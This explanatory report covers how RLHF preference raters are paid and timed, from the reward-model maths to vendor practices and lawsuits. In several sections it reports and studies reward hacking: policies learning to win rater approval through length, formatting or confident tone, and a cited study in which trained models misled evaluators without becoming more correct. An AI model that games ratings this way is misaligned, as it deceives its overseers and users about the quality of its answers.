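# How Annotator Pay and Speed Targets Affect the Exploitability of Preference Raters

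## How human ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its behaviour, whereas older methods used a scoring rule that an engineer wrote in advance. Developers of large language models apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted approval. The people comparing answers, called preference raters here, are often contract workers. Many work through vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit, pay and manage raters for AI developers. A vendor may pay by the task, limit the time for each one or require a certain number per hour. The question is whether such terms make raters read less carefully,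 and whether a model can then win approval with length, formatting or a confident tone when its answers are no better.

RLHF exists because good behaviour is hard to write down as a formula. Hand-written rewards tend to favour things that usually accompany success but have no value of their own, and a system trained hard on such a reward ends up producing those things. Human feedback was meant to avoid this problem. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a system's goal from comparisons between behaviours. They note that this solution is disputed, partly because a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment, which would bring back the original problem.

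### One comparison, followed through

Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF. A user asks for the capital of France, and a rater chooses between answer A, "Paris.", and answer B, "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The rater picks B.

The rater may have chosen B after reading both answers and valuing its extra facts, or after glancing at the screen and taking the longer one. A rater with more time might have marked B down, because French governments have since sat at Versailles, Bordeaux and Vichy, which makes the date of 987 arguable. The training data records only that B beat A. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, but Lambert notes that developers almost always reduce the reply to a winner and a loser before training.

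Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team produced a starting model by training GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of some 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can determine 36 comparisons.

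From those comparisons the team trained a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between that number and the rater's choice is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers B to A) = σ( r(B) − r(A) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that the rater prefers B. A gap of one point in B's favour gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it.

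Suppose the reward model starts by scoring both Paris answers at zero, which gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and the rater chooses B. Training minimises −log P(the rater's choice), which raises r(B) and lowers r(A). The size of the gradient on the gap, r(B) − r(A), is one minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice, so a choice that already had a high probability barely changes the gap. If many raters see this pair and 73% choose B, the gap settles near 1, because log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. The gap becomes the log odds of the raters' choices, so it reflects both their good and bad reasons for choosing B.

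Raters are not involved in the last stage of training. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives prompts with no human labels (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case) and writes an answer to each, which the reward model scores. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy in small steps, making answers more likely if they scored better than expected and less likely if they scored worse. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of Italy, even though no rater ever compared two answers about Rome. If the reward model has generalised from the Paris example, it scores "Rome – the capital since 1871, home of the Colosseum" higher than "Rome.", and the policy gradually shifts toward answers of that form across the whole range of questions it handles.

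Left alone, the policy would keep drifting for as long as the score kept rising, including into odd kinds of text that no rater had ever judged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. For an answer y to a prompt x, the policy maximises

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how much departure costs. If the policy has become four times as likely to write the Rome answer with the Colosseum in it, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.2 the answer loses 0.28 of a point. (Averaged over the policy's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.) The penalty limits how far the policy moves, and it is blind to direction. A shift toward padding costs exactly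 as much as an equally large shift toward accuracy.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, training a new reward model and optimising again. Later raters then judge text that earlier raters' preferences have already shaped.

### How much of this work people still do

No reliable percentage exists for the human share of preference data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose text runs into 2026, calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly, a method that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from both human and AI feedback. For tasks without such a check, preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms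 of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a good answer, written by a domain expert or a language model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a set-up in which a language model judges each criterion and the results are combined into one reward. AI systems have also taken over much of the comparing. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at $1 to $10 or more per prompt and that of an AI comparison at under one cent. He reports that AI-written text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers used in the first stage. For preference data, he says academic work finds AI labels comparable, but the leading laboratories still use human data and treat it as a competitive advantage. He also points to studies in which the best mixture sent the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a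 model. At those prices, human labels are probably a minority by count, though if developers follow these studies, they are also the labels that require the most reading.

### Three things that a high score could mean

A high score from the reward model is useful only if it reflects what the developer wanted. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities. R* measures what the developer wants, such as whether a program is correct. Establishing it usually takes several experts without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. R^human measures what a rater approves in the time available. R^train is what the reward model, or another automatic stand-in for the rater, predicts. The policy trains only on R^train, which can differ from R* because the rater misjudged the output or because the reward model mispredicted the rater's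 approval.

In a pilot study for Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and seldom tried awkward inputs. The researchers designed their training reward, R^train, to match this behavior by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests in a suite that averaged 34 tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two humans' verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts. A reward can therefore predict raters' verdicts well while being a poor measure of correctness. After the policy was trained on R^train, evaluators approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were barely more correct.

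In the same study's question-answering task, evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at ordinary speed. The time limit may have contributed to the gap, but the experiment cannot show how much because everyone worked under the same limit. A policy can apparently exploit the judgments of unhurried raters too. For one version of the task, the reward model came from people who had judged without a time limit, and approval still rose by 6 points with hardly any gain in correctness.

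The usual quality checks on rating data do not measure the gap between what raters approve of and what developers want. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and that the reward model predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time. The reward model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would. This is reassuring about the step from R^human to R^train, but it is almost no evidence about the step from R* to R^human, because two raters also agree when both prefer an answer for its length.

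### Surface cues and exploitability

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that a person can judge without checking the content, such as length, bullet points, headings or a confident tone. A third answer to the question about France could be "Paris. The capital of France is, without any doubt, Paris." This is longer and more emphatic than "Paris." but gives the same information. Raters who read both attentively should split about evenly or lean toward the short one. Suppose that 60 in 100 raters pick the padded version when they skim, meaning that they read only part of the answers or don't check the claims. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the padding then adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, to the reward, and the policy can gain this on any question where padding has the same effect.

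Exploitability is how much a policy can raise its ratings by adding a cue without improving the answer. In the invented example, it is ten percentage points of approval. The definition holds substance fixed because longer answers are often better, as B arguably was, and a rater who prefers them may be judging well. A raw correlation between length and approval is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

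Lambert's textbook lists several such biases in preference data, including verbosity, formatting habits and "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer has an outsized influence on the choice. Raters who stop reading early would likely show prefix bias, but it could also have other causes, such as a first impression that affects how raters judge an answer they read in full.

### The argument still to be tested

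The case that pay and pace make models worse runs through four claims.

1. Piece rates (a fixed payment per task, however long it takes), timers and throughput quotas make raters read less of what they compare.
2. Raters who read less rely more on surface cues. They might simply guess more often, which would be a different problem.
3. Raters share that reliance, so their mistakes point the same way and survive averaging, and the reward model learns the cue as though it were quality.
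4. Training against the reward model amplifies the lean, until the policy's answers carry more of the cue than the raters' own choices would lead one to expect.

The last two claims can be true even if the first two are false. Lambert thinks some of the biases in preference data, such as flattery of the user's opinions, reflect issues in people that labelling instructions seldom cover. If well-paid raters with plenty of time also like long, confident answers, the policy will learn to write them, and changing the pay scheme will do little to prevent this.

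A practitioners' rule of thumb also counts against the third claim. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert repeats a rule from early debates over AI feedback that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI-generated preference data is the reverse. If this also held for hurried raters, rushing them would mostly add random errors that favour no particular kind of answer. A developer could average these out by buying more labels, and the policy would gain no cue to exploit. However, the rule compares people with machines, not hurried raters with unhurried ones, and Lambert presents it as colloquial.

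Outsiders can check little of this against the systems that matter most. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that how a laboratory's instructions affect the labels, and through them the finished model's behaviour, remains largely unaudited. Most of the evidence on the four claims therefore has to come from raters' accounts of their work, experiments on other kinds of paid online tasks, and the few public preference datasets.

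## How preference raters are paid and timed

Whether a rater loses money by reading responses to the end depends on the pay rule, and a vendor can apply several at once. For example, a rater may earn an hourly wage, have a time limit on each task, take unpaid tests to join a project, and lose access to the project for working slowly. Here are the main rules, applied to a hypothetical rater who earns $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute, on tasks that the vendor expects to take five minutes.

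| Rule | How it works for this rater | What one more minute on a task costs |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $1.25 for each accepted task | 25 cents, because the minute could have gone to another task |
| Hourly pay | $15 for each hour worked | Nothing |
| Hourly pay with a timer | $15 an hour, but pay stops at five minutes or the task expires | Nothing before the limit, then 25 cents, or the whole $1.25 if the task expires |
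| Reduced pay after an expected time | $15 an hour for five minutes, then (say) $7.50 an hour | Nothing at first, then 12.5 cents |
| Throughput quota | $15 an hour, with 12 tasks an hour required | Nothing while the rater is ahead of the quota, then whatever penalty the vendor sets |
| Accuracy bonus | Extra pay for a high score on tasks that the vendor checks | The minute may earn money, if it raises the score |
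| Unpaid training | No pay for reading instructions or taking tests | 25 cents for each minute spent on the instructions |
| Removal for slowness | $15 an hour, until the vendor locks the rater out | A small chance of losing all later pay |

Only the accuracy bonus pays for careful reading, and it works only as well as the vendor measures accuracy. A vendor that scored raters by their agreement with one another would reward them for guessing the popular answer. Such bonuses predate chatbots. In 2017, Google's search raters, who judge the quality of search results, could earn up to $17.40 an hour with excellent scores, 29% more than the $13.50 other raters earned, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Vendor Slashes Quality Raters Hours; Will It Impact Search Quality?* (2017).

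### When an hourly wage works like a piece rate

Suppose a vendor pays raters by the minute but stops paying after a set time on each task. Once a task reaches that limit, the rater is in effect paid a piece rate equal to the per-minute wage times the limit, so each extra minute lowers their hourly earnings. At $15 an hour with a five-minute limit, the piece rate is $1.25. A rater who takes ten minutes to check the claims in an answer earns $7.50 an hour, while one who submits after five minutes earns $15 an hour.

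Piece rates and timers affect raters differently when a task takes less than the time limit. A piece-rate worker gains by finishing a three-minute task in two minutes, but an hourly rater with a five-minute timer does not, and may lose pay if the next task is slow to arrive and the wait is unpaid. A piece rate should therefore make raters read less carefully on every task, and a timer mainly on long or difficult ones.

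A timer also lets a vendor pay less per judgment without lowering the hourly wage. At $16 an hour, a task with a 30-minute limit costs the vendor up to $8. Halving the limit cuts the maximum to $4. This is one reason the hourly rates that vendors publish and newspapers report are a poor guide to how carefully raters can work.

None of this proves that raters hurry. A conscientious rater can run past the limit and accept the lower pay to keep reading carefully. That is harder to keep up if slow raters also lose access to the work.

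### What a rater can read in five minutes

A rater comparing two 500-word answers has 1,000 words to read. At 250 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speed for an adult reading English silently, reading both once takes four minutes. A five-minute timer then leaves one minute to read the user's prompt, compare the answers and enter a verdict. A rater who reads 200 words a minute has no time left for those steps. With shorter timers, even a rater reading 250 words a minute can't finish both answers, getting through 750 words in three minutes, one answer in two minutes, or half an answer in one minute.

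Fact-checking adds to this time. Suppose each of the two answers makes ten factual claims and a web search settles each claim in 30 seconds, which is optimistic for anything technical. Checking all twenty claims takes ten minutes, which brings the total to about fourteen. A five-minute timer leaves about one minute for checking, enough for two claims if the rater does nothing else with it.

A five-minute limit can be ample for one comparison and far too short for the next, depending largely on the length of the answers. Two 100-word answers take 48 seconds to read, and a rater who finds a decisive error in the first paragraph may not need to read the rest. Public accounts of raters' time limits seldom give the length of the answers, so readers can rarely tell from them how much of the text a rater had time to read.

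### Which jobs are preference rating

News reports tend to group preference rating with jobs such as image labelling and content moderation as data work. Image labellers mark objects in pictures or video, often for self-driving cars, and have no long text to skim. Content moderators sort violent, sexual or hateful material, usually against a written policy. Fraizer (2025) notes in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that the widely repeated figure of less than $2 an hour for Kenyan workers refers to people who identified violent and abusive content for OpenAI. The figure is evidence about pay in the industry, but not about how people compare two chatbot answers.

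### Google's raters at Appen and GlobalLogic

The best-documented short time limits for chatbot rating come from Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that outside companies, including Appen and Accenture, supplied Bard's raters. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and documents that Bloomberg obtained gave deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. At least some of this work was preference rating in the strict sense. One Appen worker had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance.

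The instructions may have mattered as much as the time allowed. Raters were told to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", and that judging helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check. One worked example treated a wrong release date for a Michael Jackson film as a minor fault. A rater who left a claim unchecked could therefore have been following the guidelines, and more time alone might not have led to more checking.

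Google, however, told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other attributes, that ratings did not directly affect its models' output, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. Dividing the work like this is reasonable if someone else checks the facts. If Google did ask these raters to judge the surface of an answer, their attention to it would not be a sign of haste.

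Ed Stackhouse, who rated for Google through Appen, warned Congress in a May 2023 letter that the pace of review could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In June he said raters got two minutes for a task that would take 15 (Fortune, 2023). By September, in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (Stackhouse, 2023), he put it at two or three minutes for a task that takes ten minutes to verify. The documents support the short limits, but the estimates of how long the work needs are his own, and they vary. He was also campaigning for a union, which gave him a reason to stress the worst cases, though he had ten years' experience of the job and put his name to the claim when most of his colleagues would not.

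Other raters described similar limits. An Insider report summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* put task times at 60 seconds to several minutes. One rater described having 60 seconds for a task that needed three hours of research. A search rater in Oklahoma wrote in Fortune (2024) that they had a few minutes to label each result, less than the job needed, and could spend unpaid hours waiting for the next task. Both accounts are testimony, and the Oklahoma rater was judging search results, which may differ in length from a chatbot's answers.

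Stackhouse earned $14.50 an hour, so reading slowly did not directly reduce his pay, but he said an automated system could lock out a rater who took too long, and getting back in could take days or weeks without pay. Raters could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also trigger a lockout. Appen limited raters to 29 hours a week in 2023, according to Michigan Public (2023), so a one-week lockout would cost a rater up to $420.50, while a three-minute task paid about 73 cents. If running over on a single task raised the chance of a week's lockout by more than 1 in 580, the expected loss would exceed the pay for that task. Raters can therefore feel more pressure to hurry under this rule than under a piece rate, even if the vendor seldom enforces it.

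The evidence for the lockouts is workers' testimony, and Google contested part of it. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets and said that Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba. In June 2023 Appen dismissed six raters, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American workers' right to organise, that the dismissals were retaliation for organising and for Stackhouse's letter. Appen reinstated them within weeks and, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, gave them back pay. The episode helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from unnamed people, though it doesn't settle whether the time limits were too short.

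GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, began recruiting "super raters" for Google in 2023. Many held advanced degrees, and their work included grading and rewriting AI answers. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters on its Google contract by May 2025, with starting pay of $16 an hour for generalists and $20 or more for super raters. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports higher pay, citing a worker who told WIRED that super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they did the same work through subcontractors. By the worker's figures, subcontracted super raters earned about two-thirds of the direct rate.

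These are all hourly rates, so they don't determine how long a rater has for each task. Fraizer reports that in 2025, after GlobalLogic had laid off hundreds of workers, managers told one team of super raters that its workload would increase. Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic set a 97% accuracy target for content moderators, but nothing suggests that it applied to people comparing answers.

In its guidelines for Gemini, GlobalLogic once told reviewers to skip any prompt that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, Android Authority reported. Skipping removes the tasks on which a short time limit does the most harm, because raters without the background need the most time to check an answer. Where a vendor discourages skipping, as Stackhouse said happened at Appen, those tasks remain under the same time limit.

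GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google has said of both vendors that the supplier is the employer and decides pay and conditions. It told WIRED that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct, but it is not public whether those audits cover time per task.

### Scale AI's Remotasks and Outlier

Remotasks is the older of the two main platforms Scale AI has used for this kind of labour. A 2023 Washington Post investigation, republished by SME as *Ak sa sťažujete, deaktivujú vás. Ako technologická spoločnosť vykorisťuje Filipíncov*, drew on accounts from 36 current and former freelancers in the Philippines. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled a payment after they finished the work. Their tasks ranged from distinguishing pedestrians from palm trees in images to correcting text for language models. Scale replied that delays and interruptions were extremely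 rare and that it kept improving the pay system. The finding concerns unreliable pay more than pace, and much of the work was not preference rating.

Contributors to Outlier, the newer platform, write, rank and check chatbot answers. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which draws on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, a 24-fold range. Outlier's terms allow it to withhold payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason. One worker told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that they had earned $20 to $30 but received nothing because Outlier suspended their account for breaking a policy. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did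 not answer its specific questions. If raters can lose pay for reasons that have little to do with how carefully they work, they have less to gain by spending a long time on any one task.

Former contributor Steve McKinney filed the main court case over Outlier's pay, McKinney v. Scale AI, in San Francisco in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced their pay by algorithm, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). It also alleged that Scale docked pay when a task ran longer than its time estimate, as King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* describes. Under that arrangement, an hourly wage becomes a piece rate once a task passes the limit. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says*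 (2024) reported the complaint's claim that workers had too little time to develop safeguards, which included drafting replies to questions about self-harm and violence. A shortage of time for writing replies doesn't show that people who compared answers were equally rushed.

Scale and its co-defendants agreed to a $12.5 million settlement covering people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November, Infobae reports. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the contributors were independent contractors. Such a settlement leaves the allegation about docked pay untested. The federal Department of Labor had also investigated Scale but dropped the inquiry in May 2025, on the day another former worker filed a separate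 wage suit, according to Gazetteer SF.

Complaints about Outlier repeatedly mention unpaid preparation. Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary* reports that members of a Reddit group for its workers described onboarding that took days. The Clarkson Law Firm, which represents McKinney, alleges that Scale required off-the-clock work for training and for getting to know each project. If a rater spends two unpaid hours on the instructions and then gets ten paid hours at $15, the real wage is $12.50 an hour, and it falls further if the project ends early. Such a rater is not paid to study the guidelines, though any instruction to look past length and polish would be in them. Unpaid training could instead make raters more careful, since people who have already invested hours in a project may not want to lose it.

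The clearest reported reward for speed is a more recent one, from Outlier. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reported in October 2026 that Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years with the Paris research collective DiPLab, said it had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A rater who worked 16 of those hours without a break would have 4.8 minutes for each task, and one who worked ten hours would have three. The bonus averages 50 cents to $1 per task, but it is paid only when all 200 are complete, so a rater who has finished 190 with an hour left would lose $100 or more by not finishing the last ten.

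Le Bonniec's figures come from interviews with workers, and he did not specify which tasks carried the bonus. If those tasks were short, completing 200 in a day might not be difficult. Scale called the claims of worker surveillance at Outlier unfounded and inaccurate the day after the privacy group NOYB filed complaints about it. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale said that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task, and that some projects record time and screen activity with a tool that workers switch on themselves. A rate known in advance can still reward speed, although it is fairer to the worker. Scale also did not say in its reply whether pay falls when a task overruns.

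Scale AI had already announced some changes to the platform's terms in *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025): more detailed payment records, a wider choice of projects and a way to ask for more context on feedback. It said contributors' comments had prompted the changes. The announcement did not change time limits, but a wider choice of projects could relieve time pressure if raters can avoid projects with poorly set time limits.

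### Surge AI

Surge AI, which recruits many of its raters through a platform called DataAnnotation, faces similar allegations, though with less public evidence. In May 2025 a California worker, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II, filed a proposed class action over work on chatbot responses for companies including Meta and OpenAI. He alleged that training was unpaid and that near-impossible time limits led to docked pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reported that the suit also claims annotators went without a minimum wage, overtime pay and rest breaks. Surge did not respond to the Los Angeles Times.

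The Clarkson Law Firm brought both this case and McKinney's, so the similarity between the two complaints is weaker corroboration than two independent accounts would be. Interviews by the journalist Josh Dzieza provide some separate support. He spoke to more than 30 workers from platforms of this kind, and nearly all of them described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae's summary of Posada's essay. One had earned $21 an hour until her project ended, and days later she saw the same work return under another name at $16. She was labelling videos for Meta rather than rating preferences, though, and a pay cut doesn't necessarily change how long a worker looks at each item.

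## How outsourcing changes what developers know about ratings

A vendor that pays and times raters also keeps most of the records of how they worked. The AI developer buying the ratings may see only the raters' choices and a bill, which makes it hard to tell whether the raters had time to read what they compared.

### The chain from developer to rater

Josh Dzieza also followed one worker, whom he calls Katya, through two companies that act as intermediaries between developers and raters. She answered an ad from the recruiter Crossing Hurdles for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The ad led her to Mercor, a vendor that hires professionals to produce training data, where an AI system interviewed her. Mercor's offer required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Managers called the developer only "the client" and did not tell her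 what the project was for, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Dzieza's feature for The Verge. Her first project, writing prompts and ideal answers, stopped after two days. On her second, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

Crossing Hurdles found Katya, but Mercor hired her. A subcontractor, by contrast, hires raters itself and keeps part of what the vendor pays for their work. That may be why GlobalLogic's subcontracted super raters earned about two-thirds as much as its direct hires.

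Most of these contracts are confidential and projects differ, so the table shows a plausible division of control that won't fit every case.

| Link | Who sets the price | Who sets the pace | Who checks quality | Who sees the time logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and vendor | The two negotiate a price per task or per hour | The developer sets deadlines and volume, and sometimes the time for each task | The developer can re-check a sample | The developer sees billed hours under an hourly contract, and possibly nothing under a per-task one |
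| Vendor and subcontractor | The two negotiate, within what the developer pays | The vendor passes on its targets, which the subcontractor can tighten | Either company | Whichever company runs the tracking software |
| Vendor or subcontractor and rater | The company that hires the rater | The same company, through timers and quotas | Reviewers, who are often contractors too | The company, and sometimes the rater |

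Developers have the most say over what raters look for. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes at least seven confidential manuals for Google's projects that Scale AI had left publicly accessible. The manuals covered weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and included instructions for contractors on handling them.

A developer can also set the time limit for each task while the vendor tracks raters' time. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Victoria, a communications freelancer whom a talent broker hired for a project at a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and Victoria received no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time, and she went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Victoria dealt with the broker, so she may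 not have known for certain who ordered the cut. If the client did, it knew the time limit but may not have known what raters stopped doing to meet it.

Contractors often check the work of other contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what each user wants, and rate and critique several answers. Some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), and part of that workforce reviews the rest. Reviewing doesn't always pay as well as the original work. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe) reports that Outlier advertised $50 an hour to a friend of the writer, a mathematics student, but half his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid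 $25 an hour. He was writing mathematics problems and correcting a model's reasoning, not comparing answers. But if reviewers of ratings are paid on similar terms, a developer that relies on their approval is trusting a second group of people whose reading it can't see.

Some of the secrecy is for ordinary commercial reasons, since the data can reveal how a developer trains its models. Meta paused its work with Mercor after hackers breached the company in 2026, and Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* attributes the worry mainly to the risk of exposing training methods to rivals. The secrecy also means that a rater who thinks the time limit is too short can complain only to the vendor, which may have set the limit or promised the client that its raters could meet it.

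### Two layers of hidden effort

The developer can't observe how the vendor manages its raters, including how long the timers run, how many ratings a second person checks, and what happens to someone who works slowly. It may not even know whether the raters were paid. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports a survey of 30 Latin American annotators in which half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample was small, covered many kinds of annotation, and came partly from people willing to discuss their conditions. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, which also sells annotation.

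The vendor knows its own rules, but it can't see whether raters read the answers. Mercor's workers must install time-tracking software, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. Such software can show that a rater skimmed. A rater who submits a verdict on two 500-word answers after 40 seconds has had time to read about 170 of the 1,000 words at ordinary speed. A log of five minutes is much less informative, because the rater may have read carefully or may have skimmed for a minute and then looked at their phone. A developer with access to the logs could discard the fastest ratings but still couldn't identify the careful ones.

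Raters often don't know how platforms measure their work either. Dzieza, in a passage quoted by Longreads, writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". A rater who doesn't know how much speed counts may hurry to be safe, even if the vendor barely measures it.

A vendor that checks raters against one another needs many duplicate ratings to tell random choosers from ordinary raters. The raters in OpenAI's 2022 study agreed 72.6% of the time, while a rater who picks between two answers at random will agree with a colleague half the time. Suppose a vendor gives 20 of each rater's comparisons to a second rater and requires 13 matches. About 13% of random choosers would pass, and about 16% of ordinary raters would fail. With 100 duplicates and a pass mark of 62, both error rates fall to about 1%, but the vendor has to buy 100 extra ratings for every person it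 tests. A rater who always picks the longer answer could pass either test if colleagues also tend to prefer longer answers.

A contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox that they either paid no attention and picked randomly or deliberately chose the worst answer. Deliberate sabotage would be easier to catch than random picking, because a rater who reliably picks the answer others reject will agree with them well under half the time.

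### Paying the vendor by the task or by the hour

A vendor's contract with the developer partly determines whether the vendor wants raters to slow down. A guide by Mercor compares contract types and recommends hourly contracts, at least to begin with. Mercor sells hourly contracts, so it has an interest in recommending them. The guide offers arguments but no measurements of label quality, though its main argument is easy to check with arithmetic.

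A vendor's payment terms affect whether it earns more or less when raters take longer. Suppose a developer pays $5 per comparison and the vendor pays its raters $20 an hour. A five-minute comparison costs the vendor $1.67 in wages and leaves it $3.33. If the rater takes ten minutes, the vendor keeps only $1.67. Under cost-plus, the arrangement Mercor uses, the developer covers the rater's pay and the vendor adds a fixed percentage as its fee. With a hypothetical fee of 30%, the vendor would earn 50 cents on the five-minute comparison and $1 on the ten-minute one.

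When a developer pays a vendor per task, the vendor may press raters to hurry even if they earn an hourly wage, because it bears the cost of slow reading and can use timers to reduce it. Mercor adds that raters who are paid per task will choose short, easy tasks, which would leave the developer with too few judgments of long answers. Prices also go out of date quickly, because instructions are "all but guaranteed to change within a month", according to the guide. If the instructions become more demanding while the rate per task stays the same, raters earn less per hour.

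Mercor concedes that hourly raters have little reason to be efficient and that vendors may recommend overqualified people. Its guide doesn't mention that a vendor on a percentage fee also earns more when raters are slow for any reason, including idleness, so the vendor probably has less reason to check which raters are actually reading. Mercor's suggested remedies for slow work include a maximum paid time per task and bonuses for volume, though it acknowledges that a cap discourages complex tasks and that bonuses can encourage speeding. Adding either to an hourly contract can bring back the pressure that hourly pay was meant to remove.

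### Rating answers outside one's expertise

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that reviewers of Google's Gemini could no longer skip a prompt just because they lacked the expertise to judge it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor, who could previously have skipped a question about law. Android Authority reported that the new guidelines required reviewers to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

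Google apparently made this rule itself. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes it as an internal Google directive that reached workers at GlobalLogic. But the explanation of why a rating carries little information could still get lost on its way back to Google. A reviewer who can't follow the chemistry in two answers can still judge their tone and layout, and the resulting score will look like any other unless the reviewer's note about this gap stays attached to it. Google could use the notes to discard or discount such ratings, but whether it does is not public.

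Google told TechCrunch, much as it had told Bloomberg about Bard, that raters judge style and format as well as content. A non-expert can give useful feedback on whether a medical answer is clear, but the rule is harder to defend if the same score is also used to measure accuracy.

### Spam and ratings written by chatbots

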